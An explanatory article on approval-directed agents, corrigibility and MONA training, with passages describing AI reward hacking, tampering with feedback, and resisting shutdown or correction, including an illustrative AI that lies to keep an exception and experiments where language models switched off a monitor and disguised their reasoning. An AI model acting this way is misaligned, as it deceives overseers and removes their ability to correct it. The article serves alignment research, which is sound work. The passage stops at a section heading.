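# Approval-directed agents: training AI to take the actions its overseer would approve of

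## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate that action. Most thinking about advanced AI instead assumes a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to best promote some outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worried that if machines as capable as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do. He proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative in a December 2014 essay, available on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects, as *Approval directed agents*.

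Christiano explains the idea with two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmax over a of E[Hugh's rating of a]

Here a is any action open to Arthur, and E[...] is the average over all the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give it. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest average, which is a*. Hugh doesn't have to score every action himself, because Arthur estimates what rating from 0 to 1 each action would get if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh's approval is a judgment on a proposed action, based on where he expects it to lead in the long run and made without waiting to see the result.

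Suppose Hugh lets an AI assistant handle his email. A goal-directed assistant needs a target, such as having as few unanswered messages as possible by evening, and it ranks its options by their effect on that number. Answering people would lower the number, but so would archiving awkward messages or filtering out complaints before they reach the inbox, and the target doesn't rule these out. An approval-directed assistant considers the same options but predicts what Hugh would think of each. It would choose a polite reply to the dentist over the filter, however well the filter would work, because it predicts that Hugh would like the reply and dislike the filter. If it can't tell whether Hugh wants to accept an invitation, it can also consider asking him, and may well rate that option highest. On many days the two assistants would behave identically. Christiano acknowledges this, noting that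 people often decide what to do next by asking what they want the end result to be.

In 2014 Christiano thought Arthur's estimates would be easiest to get from a machine that could answer questions in ordinary English, because Hugh could simply describe the rating he had in mind. Christiano was least comfortable with a system that learns from labelled examples, where "Hugh's approval" is defined only by the ratings Hugh has entered so far, and he would not have used one where the stakes were high. Learning from examples is nonetheless closest to what researchers have since built.

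### Reward, and how it goes wrong

Most of that work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, to earn more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so an agent can learn to take an action that earns little now if it leads to more reward many steps later.

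*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. One of its examples is a chatbot that tells users what they like to hear because users rate that well. An agent can also interfere with the process that produces or transmits the reward, which is called tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is and learns from the answers. The assistant may learn to nudge him over time towards simpler preferences or a habit of giving high ratings. Defining an agent as approval-directed does not rule out tampering, because Hugh's ratings still have to reach Arthur, and Arthur may be able to influence how they do.

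### The lesser of two abilities

By construction, Hugh would rate Arthur's actions above those of any other procedure, but they aren't necessarily the best actions. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may differ from the moves an optimal player would make. If Arthur finds a winning sacrifice that Hugh would still call a blunder after long thought, Arthur won't play it. Arthur also misses good moves when he fails to predict that Hugh would see their point. Christiano therefore concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less capable.

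In a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players but that they later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent whose foresight has to make sense to a human overseer would find such a move hard, perhaps impossible, to learn.

Hugh's role, though, depends on how well he can judge, and people can often judge better than they can perform. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each played two games of a bowling video game, then trained an agent to play it by giving feedback as it played. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. Bowling is easy to judge because anyone can see the pins fall, so the result is only weak evidence about work in which telling good from bad is itself the hard part.

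Christiano suggests several ways to raise Hugh's side of the bound. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can think for much longer than any real decision would justify, with the help of powerful computers, assistants or hindsight. He can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate each of Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, each informed by Hugh's careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also advise Hugh on the ratings, or oversee a more powerful successor. All of these strengthen the overseer, which under the bound is the only way to improve decisions once Arthur is more capable than Hugh.

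In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano says that the users who oversee an AI system must be roughly its intellectual peers, though "within striking distance" is enough. He thinks it would be fine for a person to need a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. His main proposal for keeping people that close, which became known as amplification, is to have a person consult copies of an AI system while judging a decision.

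Some supporters of approval-direction don't believe this can work. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is deliberate gibberish, standing in for a plan that neither the present overseer nor the AI's learned imitation of him would understand. The post rejects Christiano's methods for strengthening the overseer and acknowledges that it has no replacement.

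### What Christiano claims for the design

Christiano's first argument on Arbital is that the builders of an approval-directed agent have to commit to few decisions in advance. The builders of a goal-directed agent must choose its goal first, and a capable agent with the wrong goal may never correct it. It may also never correct a poor theory of decision-making, bad starting assumptions about the world, or a mistaken attitude towards infinite quantities. When something unforeseen happens, an approval-directed agent does what its overseer, Hugh, would approve of in that situation, so nobody has to decide what it should do until then. It can also look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to.

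He also expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, Arthur behaves halfheartedly, and Hugh soon notices. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of that cleverness goes unused. By contrast, a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to pursue it hard and to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

This is plausible for a lazy Hugh and less so for other errors. Christiano notes that if the builders specified the wrong overseer, that overseer, if rational, would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh so that Hugh never finds the bug. He thinks this accident is unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh will probably not describe another mind as intelligent as Hugh's. He is more worried about systems that learn from examples, where an outsider might slip in false ratings. Ryan Carey raised a more general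 difficulty in a comment under the later Arbital essay. Small errors about what people want may be harmless if an agent picks from the sort of actions people normally take, but an agent that searches for the single highest-rated action, as Arthur does, can still land on an extreme one that nobody foresaw.

The remaining advantage Christiano gives is that people can start with a modest agent and a modest overseer, then improve both together in small steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. Applying this to outcomes requires an overseer who can, at least in principle, evaluate the entire future of the universe, whereas a modest overseer is enough to judge a modest agent's next action. Along the way, the simple overseers must approve of handing over to more powerful ones and be able to recognise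 real improvements.

He ended the essay with three doubts. Two were whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether examples could define approval well enough. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he considered the most important, was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. For instance, an agent that has to predict Hugh well might come to pursue good predictions as a goal. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

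### Corrigibility, narrow and broad

The property that Christiano most hoped to get from approval is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the word into the technical literature for an agent that meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
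- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

They then narrowed the question to a shutdown button, because they could describe that case mathematically. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. None of the solutions they examined met all their requirements. Much of the later work starts from this narrow sense. Nayebi (2026), for example, lists "shutdown when asked" first when restating their conditions.

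Christiano uses "corrigibility" in "the broadest possible sense". In a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*, he asks for AI systems that keep him informed about what they are doing and help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, make better decisions, clarify what he wants, and gain resources and stay in effective control of them. They should also keep doing all of this over time. An email assistant could always obey its off-switch and still fail this test if it left Hugh with a false belief about what it had sent in his name. Christiano suggests in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that this broad kind of deference follows almost immediately from choosing actions by approval, since overseers generally disapprove of being misled or overruled.

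### Imitators and value learners

Approval-directed agents are one kind of what Christiano calls act-based agents, a name he credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Act-based agents serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. The later Arbital essay describes two other kinds. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner works out which action the user would prefer it to take. In the example of Hugh's email, the imitation learner sends the reply Hugh would have dictated. The narrow value learner might notice that he likes short answers to suppliers and write one. The approval-directed agent can send a reply Hugh would never have thought of, as long as he would rate it highly on reading it.

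Christiano returns to chess to show that "narrow" is a matter of degree. A player can have increasingly broad preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect that winning would bring, and living a fulfilling life. Preferences about the separate steps of thought that produce a move are narrower still. He admits he can't say exactly where along this range the important differences lie.

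### From TAMER to MONA

The rule Arthur follows was in use before Christiano's essay of December 2014 proposed it as an approach to AI safety. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person gives numerical feedback while an agent acts. The agent learns to predict that feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) explains that such feedback differs from ordinary reward because the teacher has already taken an action's long-term consequences into account. Two later methods are both called COACH. Uesato and colleagues group the first, from 2015, with TAMER as early proof that learning from approval was practical. The second, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. When Christiano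 republished his essay in 2018, in a series on amplification, he had dropped one of its pessimistic conclusions and thought that the standard way of training neural networks could probably produce approval-directed agents. Experiments aimed at the safety claims came later. In 2020 Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where agents could tamper with their own feedback. This method trains on ratings of actions drawn independently of those the agent takes. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested MONA on two language-model tasks and a small grid-based game. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of its usefulness.

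## The case that approval makes an agent corrigible, and the objections

A goal-directed agent has a reason to resist correction. Hugh's email assistant, for example, would leave more messages unanswered if he switched it off or changed its target. Soares and colleagues assumed that agents have this incentive by default and looked for a way to cancel it. In his 2017 post on corrigibility, Christiano argues that act-based agents are generally an exception, because the people they serve have preferences about whether an agent protects its goal.

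### Christiano's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. People care about how an AI system treats them as well as about the work it does. They want it to stop when they press the off-button, to tell them the truth and to let them fix it.
2. An act-based agent serves its overseer's short-term preferences, and these are among them.
3. If the overseer is generally unhappy with how correctable the agent is, the agent must have misjudged what he wants.
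4. That mistake is hard to make. Even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the button, and that they don't want it to lie to them.
5. So the agent needs no special machinery to be corrigible. It switches off because its overseer would prefer that.

An agent might instead try to work out what Hugh values in the long run, and accept his corrections because they help it pursue those values. Christiano considers this fragile. If the agent slightly overestimates how much Hugh would value punctuality on reflection, it will see some of his corrections as obstacles to what he really values and have a reason to evade them. Christiano sees the same danger in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent infers a person's values and acts on them. An act-based agent responds directly to Hugh's wish to stay in control,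 so a mistake about punctuality needn't stop it from accepting correction.

Yudkowsky objected to step 4, suggesting that predicting what people mind looks easy only to people. Christiano disagrees because he thinks it is much easier to work out whether a proposed action would mislead somebody than to invent a successful deception, so an agent clever enough to deceive Hugh should also be able to tell that he would object. He adds that such predictions should improve as agents get smarter, and that researchers will have a great deal of evidence about them well in advance. On Arbital, he gives the extreme example that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing its user.

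This reply works best for deliberate manipulation, where the agent picks an action because it would mislead Hugh. It is weaker when misleading him is a side effect. For example, an assistant that summarises long email threads might leave out the awkward parts because Hugh has always rated short summaries well. It doesn't plan to deceive him, so it may never consider whether he would object to being deceived.

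Christiano also sets aside the problem that an agent may predict well in situations like those it trained on but badly elsewhere. He thinks any approach based on machine learning will face this problem, and that the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for cases where the system fails and training it on them. His argument also applies only to an agent he calls benign, one that actually acts on people's preferences. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on approval produces such an agent.

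Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that had learned corrigibility from examples might behave well while it was less capable than people, then do something extreme when it reconsidered the idea with greater intelligence. He suspects that corrigibility has a simple core, which an AI would grasp if it thought of itself as unfinished and of the people correcting it as entitled to finish it. He calls building such an agent the "hard problem of corrigibility", and argues that nobody should rely on a solution until it is simple enough to write down and check.

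Christiano hopes that people can supervise the separate steps of an agent's reasoning, so that it learns to reason corrigibly in the same way that it learns to reason well. He doesn't expect the agent to explicitly consider corrigibility as a principle. He gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. But he concedes that if an agent has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against such failures.

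### The broad basin of attraction

Christiano's second claim is that a corrigible agent has a reason to correct its mistakes about what people want, even if it starts out only roughly right. Most agents prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences. If an agent's goal is a distorted version of Hugh's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add new ones. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share Hugh's actual preferences. It may wrongly believe that Hugh likes formal letters, but it also knows that he would want it to understand him more accurately, so it has a reason to find the error or build a successor that will.

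Christiano concludes that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. He calls corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction", a mathematical term for a set of starting points that all lead a changing system to the same place. Designers would then only have to get close enough to human values for the agent to help with the rest. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of along a balance beam. He also relies on the idea in his plans for amplification, because a corrigible team of people and AI assistants should keep correcting small shifts in its own values.

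One participant in a later forum debate compared a corrigible agent to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe receives their signals and reprograms itself on command, they can repair almost anything else about it. If they accidentally upload software that doesn't work, it will stop responding to signals. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly push it out of the basin, and says designers have to build agents whose likely errors don't have this effect. He describes the argument as informal and doesn't expect it to convince everyone.

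In the same debate, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against Rohin Shah, later a co-author of MONA, that even an agent that started out corrigible might not stay in the basin. Byrnes asked what would keep a system corrigible while it learned. If somebody had a perfect meter for corrigibility, and training adjusted the system whenever the reading fell, he would accept that the system would become corrigible and stay so, because training reliably reduces an error that it measures. But nobody has such a meter, because much of corrigibility is hard to measure, including the motive behind an action.

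Byrnes thinks that without a way to measure corrigibility, the claim depends on the agent monitoring itself. The agent must understand corrigibility, want to be corrigible, and know itself well enough to notice and correct any drift away from it. Learning could weaken the agent's wish to be corrigible, change what it takes the word to mean, or make it worse at noticing either change.

Byrnes illustrated this with a story, which he admitted was made up and rather anthropomorphic. An AI tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. It reads a psychology textbook and realises how much she loves her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes to people, it comes to care about the friend as well. The AI then wonders what it would do if the supervisor ever tried to hurt her friend, and resolves to help her with everything except that. It is no longer corrigible. If she orders it to remove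 all exceptions, it has a reason to keep this one and lie about it.

Shah didn't think the large number of ways to drift made the claim improbable, because a single reason can rule out many possibilities at once. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 rules out every other answer. He also pointed out that a capable agent doesn't change itself at random. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but the glasses in his house are intact because the people handling them know what they are doing. He saw no special reason for pessimism about corrigibility in the story about the friend, since an AI trained to make money could drift from its goal in much the same way.

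Byrnes agreed that drift is a general problem but objected to people offering corrigibility as the solution. He doubted that wanting to keep a goal is enough to keep it, since an agent can't know what it will learn until it has learned it, and once its goals have shifted it no longer wants to shift them back. Shah's glasses example is a good answer for changes that an agent chooses with their effects in mind, but a weaker one for the changes Byrnes meant, which come about through learning.

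Another participant, Vaniver, pointed out that the debate had treated two claims as one. The first is that a fully corrigible agent will notice and correct its own lapses. The second is that a barely corrigible agent will help people complete a poor first definition of corrigibility. Vaniver found the second claim less plausible, expecting many traps in which a reasonable-looking definition never gets corrected. Shah agreed that it was much less obvious how accurate the first definition had to be, though he doubted that designers would get it wrong in a great many ways.

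Training on approval does give a rough measure of corrigibility, because an overseer can give low ratings to behaviour that looks uncooperative. This should catch an assistant that openly resists correction, but not the AI in Byrnes's story, which acts just like a fully corrigible one until its supervisor turns against her friend.

### Present verdicts and future verdicts

Although Byrnes doubts the basin, he thinks approval-direction itself may have merit. In March 2026 he published a post that tries to preserve the idea without amplification, which he rejects. He starts from 2018, when Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, compared two forms of wireheading. An agent wireheads when it takes control of the signal that is supposed to measure its success.

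Suppose an agent's task is to get a high score from a utility function, a formula that assigns numbers to outcomes. The agent can succeed by rewriting the formula. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a known solution, which is to have the agent evaluate every plan with its current formula. Rewriting the formula usually doesn't lead to outcomes that score highly under the current one, so the agent rejects the plan.

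In the hard problem, a person's judgment replaces the formula. Suppose Hugh's assistant aims for the best possible verdict from him at the end of the year. It can earn one by handling his email well, but also by hiding its mistakes or gradually persuading him to expect less. If it succeeds, Hugh will be very pleased with it in December. Approval-direction applies the same remedy as before. The assistant judges the plan to lower Hugh's expectations by what he thinks of it today, and he dislikes it. He is likely to object more strongly if the manipulation would be more effective.

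Demski saw two difficulties with this. The first is that Hugh can't sit inside the assistant and inspect its plans. Byrnes points out that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful AI systems would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in the AI's own internal terms, which people can't read. The assistant therefore needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, and the stand-in may be wrong. If it fails to recognise some unusual form of manipulation, the assistant can adopt a plan that the real Hugh would reject.

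The other difficulty is that a stand-in for Hugh knows only what Hugh knows. When Hugh judges a finished product at the end of the year, he doesn't need to follow how it was made. If his judgment has to guide every step, he must be able to evaluate half-formed ideas, and the ability bound from the previous section then applies within the agent's own reasoning. Christiano proposes amplification to address this difficulty.

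### Pride as a human example

Byrnes looks for another answer in human psychology. He describes a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. Alex admires someone, also named Hugh, who he believes values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and the plan immediately feels bad, even if he is certain he would get away with it.

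In Demski's terms, an imagined Hugh's present disapproval has blocked a plan to manipulate the real Hugh. Byrnes's own hypothesis is that the feeling comes from an innate drive in the brain, "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they see themselves as someone they admire would want them to be. If he is right, a mind with powerful general intelligence can contain the mechanism that approval-directed agents need, and an AI built on similar principles might contain it too.

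In Byrnes's analogy, the imagined Hugh is only one influence on Alex, who may still go through with the trick if other considerations outweigh it. Alex also responds to his beliefs about Hugh, which may be false. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy solves either of Demski's difficulties or leads to a safe design, and that he has no plan for building one.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, questioned whether people are a good precedent. He asked whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check mathematical work more easily. If so, human thought may have Demski's second difficulty too, and people don't prove that it can be overcome. Byrnes replied that the admired person needn't understand the work. For example, a physicist might take pride in living up to a cartoon character, who never evaluated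 a theory of physics, and be more honest at work as a result.

The reply makes the analogy less useful as a design. A cartoon character can make a physicist more honest but can't tell her which theory to pursue, so an AI built this way would need some other way to choose among technical ideas. In Christiano's proposal, the overseer's approval also determines that choice.

Dai also asked what would keep imagined approval accurate. If it drifts from what is actually good, no feedback would correct it. This is close to Demski's worry about the stand-in, and Byrnes didn't offer a solution. Dai added that decent people may be decent partly because their intelligence is limited, and that someone would soon remove that limit from an AI. He thought that people working on philosophy and strategy mostly want the approval of other living people. Byrnes answered that rare cases interested him more than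 typical ones. Some people follow their self-image even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it, so a brain can evidently work that way.

Another commenter suggested that Alex's honesty may simply be a good long-term strategy for someone who has to cooperate with others, since Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. If so, an AI that no longer needed people's cooperation, or could be sure of never being caught, would have no reason to stay honest. This explanation and Byrnes's predict the same behaviour in most everyday situations, and his example doesn't settle how often people are honest for the reason he describes.

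### Training for corrigibility directly

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, agrees with most of what Christiano says about corrigibility but doesn't want to rely on it emerging from other preferences. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the agent's only top-level goal, a strategy he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The agent would care above all about maintaining a particular relationship with its principal, the person or group with the right to correct it.

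Harms thinks Soares and colleagues lost sight of this relationship. They tried to combine one formula for doing the task with another for shutting down, and neither specified how the agent should treat the people in charge. Harms also wants a more active agent than Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky's basic requirement is that an AI shouldn't interfere with people who try to change it, and he notes that people may not want an AI to eagerly help them shut it down. Harms considers passivity a dead end. His agent would volunteer its thoughts and plans and help its principal choose freely whether to change it.

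Suppose an agent has a program that scores possible actions, and the program gives an enormous score to an unfamiliar one. Harms expects a corrigible agent to distrust the score and consult its principal. An approval-directed agent would consult only if it predicted that asking would get a higher rating than acting. Christiano also claims only that an act-based agent will be corrigible if people want it to be, so an overseer who doesn't much care about being kept informed could end up with a secretive assistant, while Harms's agent would keep reporting to that overseer.

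Training for corrigibility directly doesn't solve Byrnes's measurement problem, because the trainers still have to distinguish corrigible motives from behaviour that only looks corrigible. Research on CAST is at an early stage. One plan is to compare keeping the agent's understanding of its principal in a long-running conversation, in a written description, or in the internal settings that training adjusts. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility, and he called for more experiments.

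### Rewriting a goal so that it accepts correction

A more mathematical proposal changes whatever goal the designers have so that the agent no longer gains by resisting correction. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every properly authorised update. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking updates, including shutdown.

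Hudson's main example is a grid of tiles on which an agent has to reach a target. On the way it must cross a tile that sometimes sends a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables that tile. The designers want the agent to walk straight to the target but shut down if asked. By default, it walks straight there and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it detours to press the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it has a reason to wait on the tile until a request comes.

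The construction begins by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a 2025 version of the work, describes this as replacing the "Shutdown" button with one marked "Please Shut Down". Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. Because the agent can refuse without penalty, pressing the disabling button would only waste time.

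The designers then replace the agent's reward with

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if i = accept, and Q(s, a, refuse) if i = refuse

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and i is the agent's response to any update. Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused updates and kept pursuing that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The agent gets this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. It maximises only this immediate reward.

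For illustration, suppose that the direct route is worth 20, that the detour to the button reduces this to 16, and that the tile requests shutdown nine times out of ten. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2 | 21 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 16 | 16 |
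| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 16 | 17 |

Going directly and accepting shutdown is the worst choice under the original goal, because the agent reaches the target only one time in ten, but it is the best choice under the transformed goal.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance before someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. If blocking updates has no downside for the agent, nothing discourages it from doing so, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the channel has at least a slight downside. An extended version covers new agents that the original agent creates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents, and Hudson doesn't attempt a complete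 list.

In the first experiment, small neural networks learned a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was authorised. The transformed agents accepted authorised shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two settings where it was possible. This is about the highest rate possible, because the signal came only 90% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse almost never shut down, and pressed the button to disable the authorised tile in 63% and 80% of runs.

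The comparison with the other agents is less convincing. Hudson gave one group a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, compared with only 32 for reaching the target, yet those agents accepted shutdown in just 9% of runs. They had clearly not learned to maximize their reward, so the way they were trained may partly explain their poor result.

In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit from then on. Ordinary agents accepted updates about 5% of the time, while transformed agents accepted them 95 to 98% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents given this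 reward also tended to pass up ripe fruit next to them to seek an update.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while another model monitored their reasoning. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. After Hudson described the transformed goal in their instructions, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated about as often, as Hudson intended, because the transformation keeps the original goal. But the new instructions explicitly prohibited disabling the monitor, whereas the old ones had included a direction to avoid getting caught. The result shows that these models follow such instructions, but it is little evidence of what they would do after training on a transformed goal. Hudson expects training to work better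 and leaves that test to future work.

Unlike an approval-directed agent, a transformed agent ranks its actions by its own forecasts of reward. Hudson draws the same contrast with MONA, which uses a person's forecasts. The agent can therefore pursue a very good plan that no overseer would understand, but it will pursue a bad one just as readily until somebody sends an update, and Hudson acknowledges that it could do serious damage before then. The transformation doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people informed enough to know when to step in, and Hudson suggests that designers build such a reason into the original goal.

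## Training the agent on approval one step at a time

MONA relies on the overseer's forecasts and, unlike ordinary training, does not credit an action with later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

MONA is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, where no single step is enough by itself. Suppose Hugh's email assistant also writes the satisfaction survey that he fills in every Friday. On Monday it could write a survey that covers only the easy messages, then neglect the hard ones for the rest of the week. Writing the survey earns no reward on Monday, and neglecting the hard messages would lower the assistant's reward under a proper survey, but the two together earn a high reward.

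Training with MONA has three parts:

1. The designers split the task into steps. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment, so it might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website.
2. The overseer rates each action for how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task, without looking at what it actually leads to.
3. The training algorithm treats every step as a complete task. It makes an action more or less likely according to that step's reward alone.

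The third part mostly uses existing methods. For neural networks, Farquhar's team split each recorded run into one-step runs, added the overseer's rating to the reward where it wasn't already included, and passed the result to a standard algorithm.

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a trained agent can learn to account for the future. With "foresight-via-optimization", the algorithm passes credit back from later rewards to the earlier actions that made them possible. This process gives reinforcement learning most of its power, because it can discover strategies that nobody thought of. With "foresight-via-reward", a person judges that an action looks promising and rewards it immediately. MONA keeps only foresight-via-reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages each step only as far as the overseer sees a reason for it.

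Many developers already rate each step of an agent's work, which is called process supervision. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that people who use the term today usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of its ratings. If Friday's score counts towards Monday's action, the assistant could therefore still learn to write easy surveys, even though Hugh rates its survey on Monday.

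### The two objectives

Let s_i be the situation at step i, a an action the agent could take there, and π its policy, so that π(s_j) is the action it would take in a later situation s_j. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses

argmax over a of ( r(s_i, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, π(s_j)) ] ), with the sum running from j = i+1 to T

Here r is the reward and T is the last step of the task. E[...] is the average over the ways the rest of the task might go. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward less weight the later it comes.

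Farquhar and colleagues replace this with

argmax over a of ( r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a) )

The immediate reward, r_I, is what the agent receives for the action at that step, and is often zero until the task is finished. The approval reward, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. It replaces the sum of rewards over later steps with a single number that doesn't depend on how those steps turn out. If r_I is zero, the agent is trained to take whichever action its overseer rates highest, which is close to the rule Christiano gave Arthur.

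### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent has to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. The agent earns reward when the program passes those tests. It can write thorough tests, which are hard to pass, or trivial ones.

| Tests | Overseer's rating of the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

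Without discounting, ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher, 1.8 to 1.5. Discounting doesn't help much, since the trivial tests still have the higher total as long as γ is above 0.25. MONA uses only the ratings, so it favours the thorough tests, 0.9 to 0.8. This works even if the overseer only slightly prefers the thorough tests and doesn't realise that the trivial ones are part of a trick.

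If the overseer rated both kinds of test at 0.9, MONA wouldn't train the agent to prefer either, so which kind it wrote would depend on its habits before training. Filan pressed Lindner on this, because trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner expected a language model to tend not to write them at the start, and saw nothing in MONA that would change this, though he agreed that a reward for simplicity might. He also thought real overseers would seldom rate the two kinds equally, because even someone who can't fully judge a set of tests would find it odd if all ten were the same.

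That is a reasonable guess about people looking at ten identical tests, but the argument depends on it. If the overseer preferred the trivial tests, MONA would train the agent to write them.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the difference precise in Theorem 3.1 of their paper. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better on its training objective by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has control incentives over the current situation and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has them only over the current situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

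The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. The agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action in training. Monday's survey influences Friday's score under either method, but Friday's score counts towards Monday's action only in ordinary training. In MONA, the path doesn't end in a reward that counts, so the assistant has nothing to gain on Monday by making Friday's survey easy.

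The theorem also shows that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, because training rewards approval. If the assistant attaches a persuasive but misleading explanation to the easy survey, and Hugh rates the survey highly as a result, training will reinforce both the survey and the explanation.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour never appears. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the actions an overseer likes best at each step might happen to add up to a reward hack. An agent might also acquire goals that differ from its reward, reason about them, and take an action that commits its future self to pursuing them. They credit this worry largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's 2020 essay against myopic training. They consider the worry reasonable but don't think such behaviour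 is inevitable.

They tried to prove a stronger result but couldn't, because a myopic agent can always stumble on the first step of a hack if that step looks good for some other reason. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, since long strategies that look good but are actually bad are hard to find by luck. This is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about how common such strategies are, not on the theorem.

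### Testing MONA on code

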